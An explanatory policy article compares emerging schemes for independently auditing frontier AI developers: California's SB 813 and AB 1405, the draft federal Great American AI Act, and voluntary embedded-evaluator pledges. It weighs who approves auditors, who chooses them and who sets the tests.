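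California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations". Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency weighs them along with the applicant's expertise and independence. Companies may pay the organizations that assess them, at market rates and regardless of the result. Developers don't have to hire one, but an audit that follows the state's standards counts as relevant evidence if somebody later sues the developer, which gives a cautious company a reason to buy one.

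Earlier versions of the bill were more ambitious. One from 2025 would have protected developers of certified models from civil lawsuits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have had a state commission write the standards for assessing models. Under the final law, the state judges the verifiers and largely leaves the tests to them. A developer could therefore choose the verifier with the easiest benchmark unless the agency compares the benchmarks closely when it reads the applications, which would require people who can tell a hard cyber test from an easy one.

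AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors and, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, forbids them to negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft as premature because there were no objective standards yet for judging an auditor's quality. Without such standards, a registry can still exclude people with conflicts of interest, but buyers may mistake a listing for proof of skill.

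At the federal level, the draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire verifiers licensed by the NIST centre. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the verifiers would judge both whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether that framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Unlike an audit that only checks compliance, this one could reject a framework that allows 34 break-ins out of 40, even if the developer followed it. The centre could also revoke a verifier's licence for using obsolete methods, so verifiers would have to keep their tests current. The summary does not specify who would write the tests.

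The draft has two weaker points. Developers wouldn't have to follow their verifiers' recommendations, as Transformer notes, and verifiers would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Some protection is reasonable, because a small auditor couldn't survive a lawsuit over a large disaster, but Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors that follow best practices. The draft has little chance of passing in this Congress, mainly because it would also override state laws on developing AI models.

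In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported. The White House accord signed that month also provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. An embedded evaluator could see decisions as they are made, which a visiting auditor can't. But an evaluator who works alongside the staff for a year may adopt their assumptions, and the company can end the arrangement at any time.

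| Scheme | Who approves the auditor | Who chooses the auditor | Who sets the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST laboratory accreditation | NIST | The customer | The authors of a published standard |
| Clearinghouse proposal | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Not assigned in the four recommendations |
| Illinois SB 315 | The law sets requirements for competence | The developer | Largely the developer's framework and the auditor's judgement |
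| California SB 813 | A state agency | The developer, if it wants an audit | The verifier proposes them |
| Draft Great American AI Act | The NIST centre | The developer | Left open in the sponsors' summary |
| Voluntary pledges | No public body | The developer | The developer and the evaluator, by agreement |

Of these schemes, only NIST's existing programme clearly gives a public body the job of writing the tests. Illinois's first audits begin in just over a year, and the auditors will need to know by then what counts as a competent cyber or biological test. If no agency has published guidance on this, the developers and the firms they hire will decide it together.
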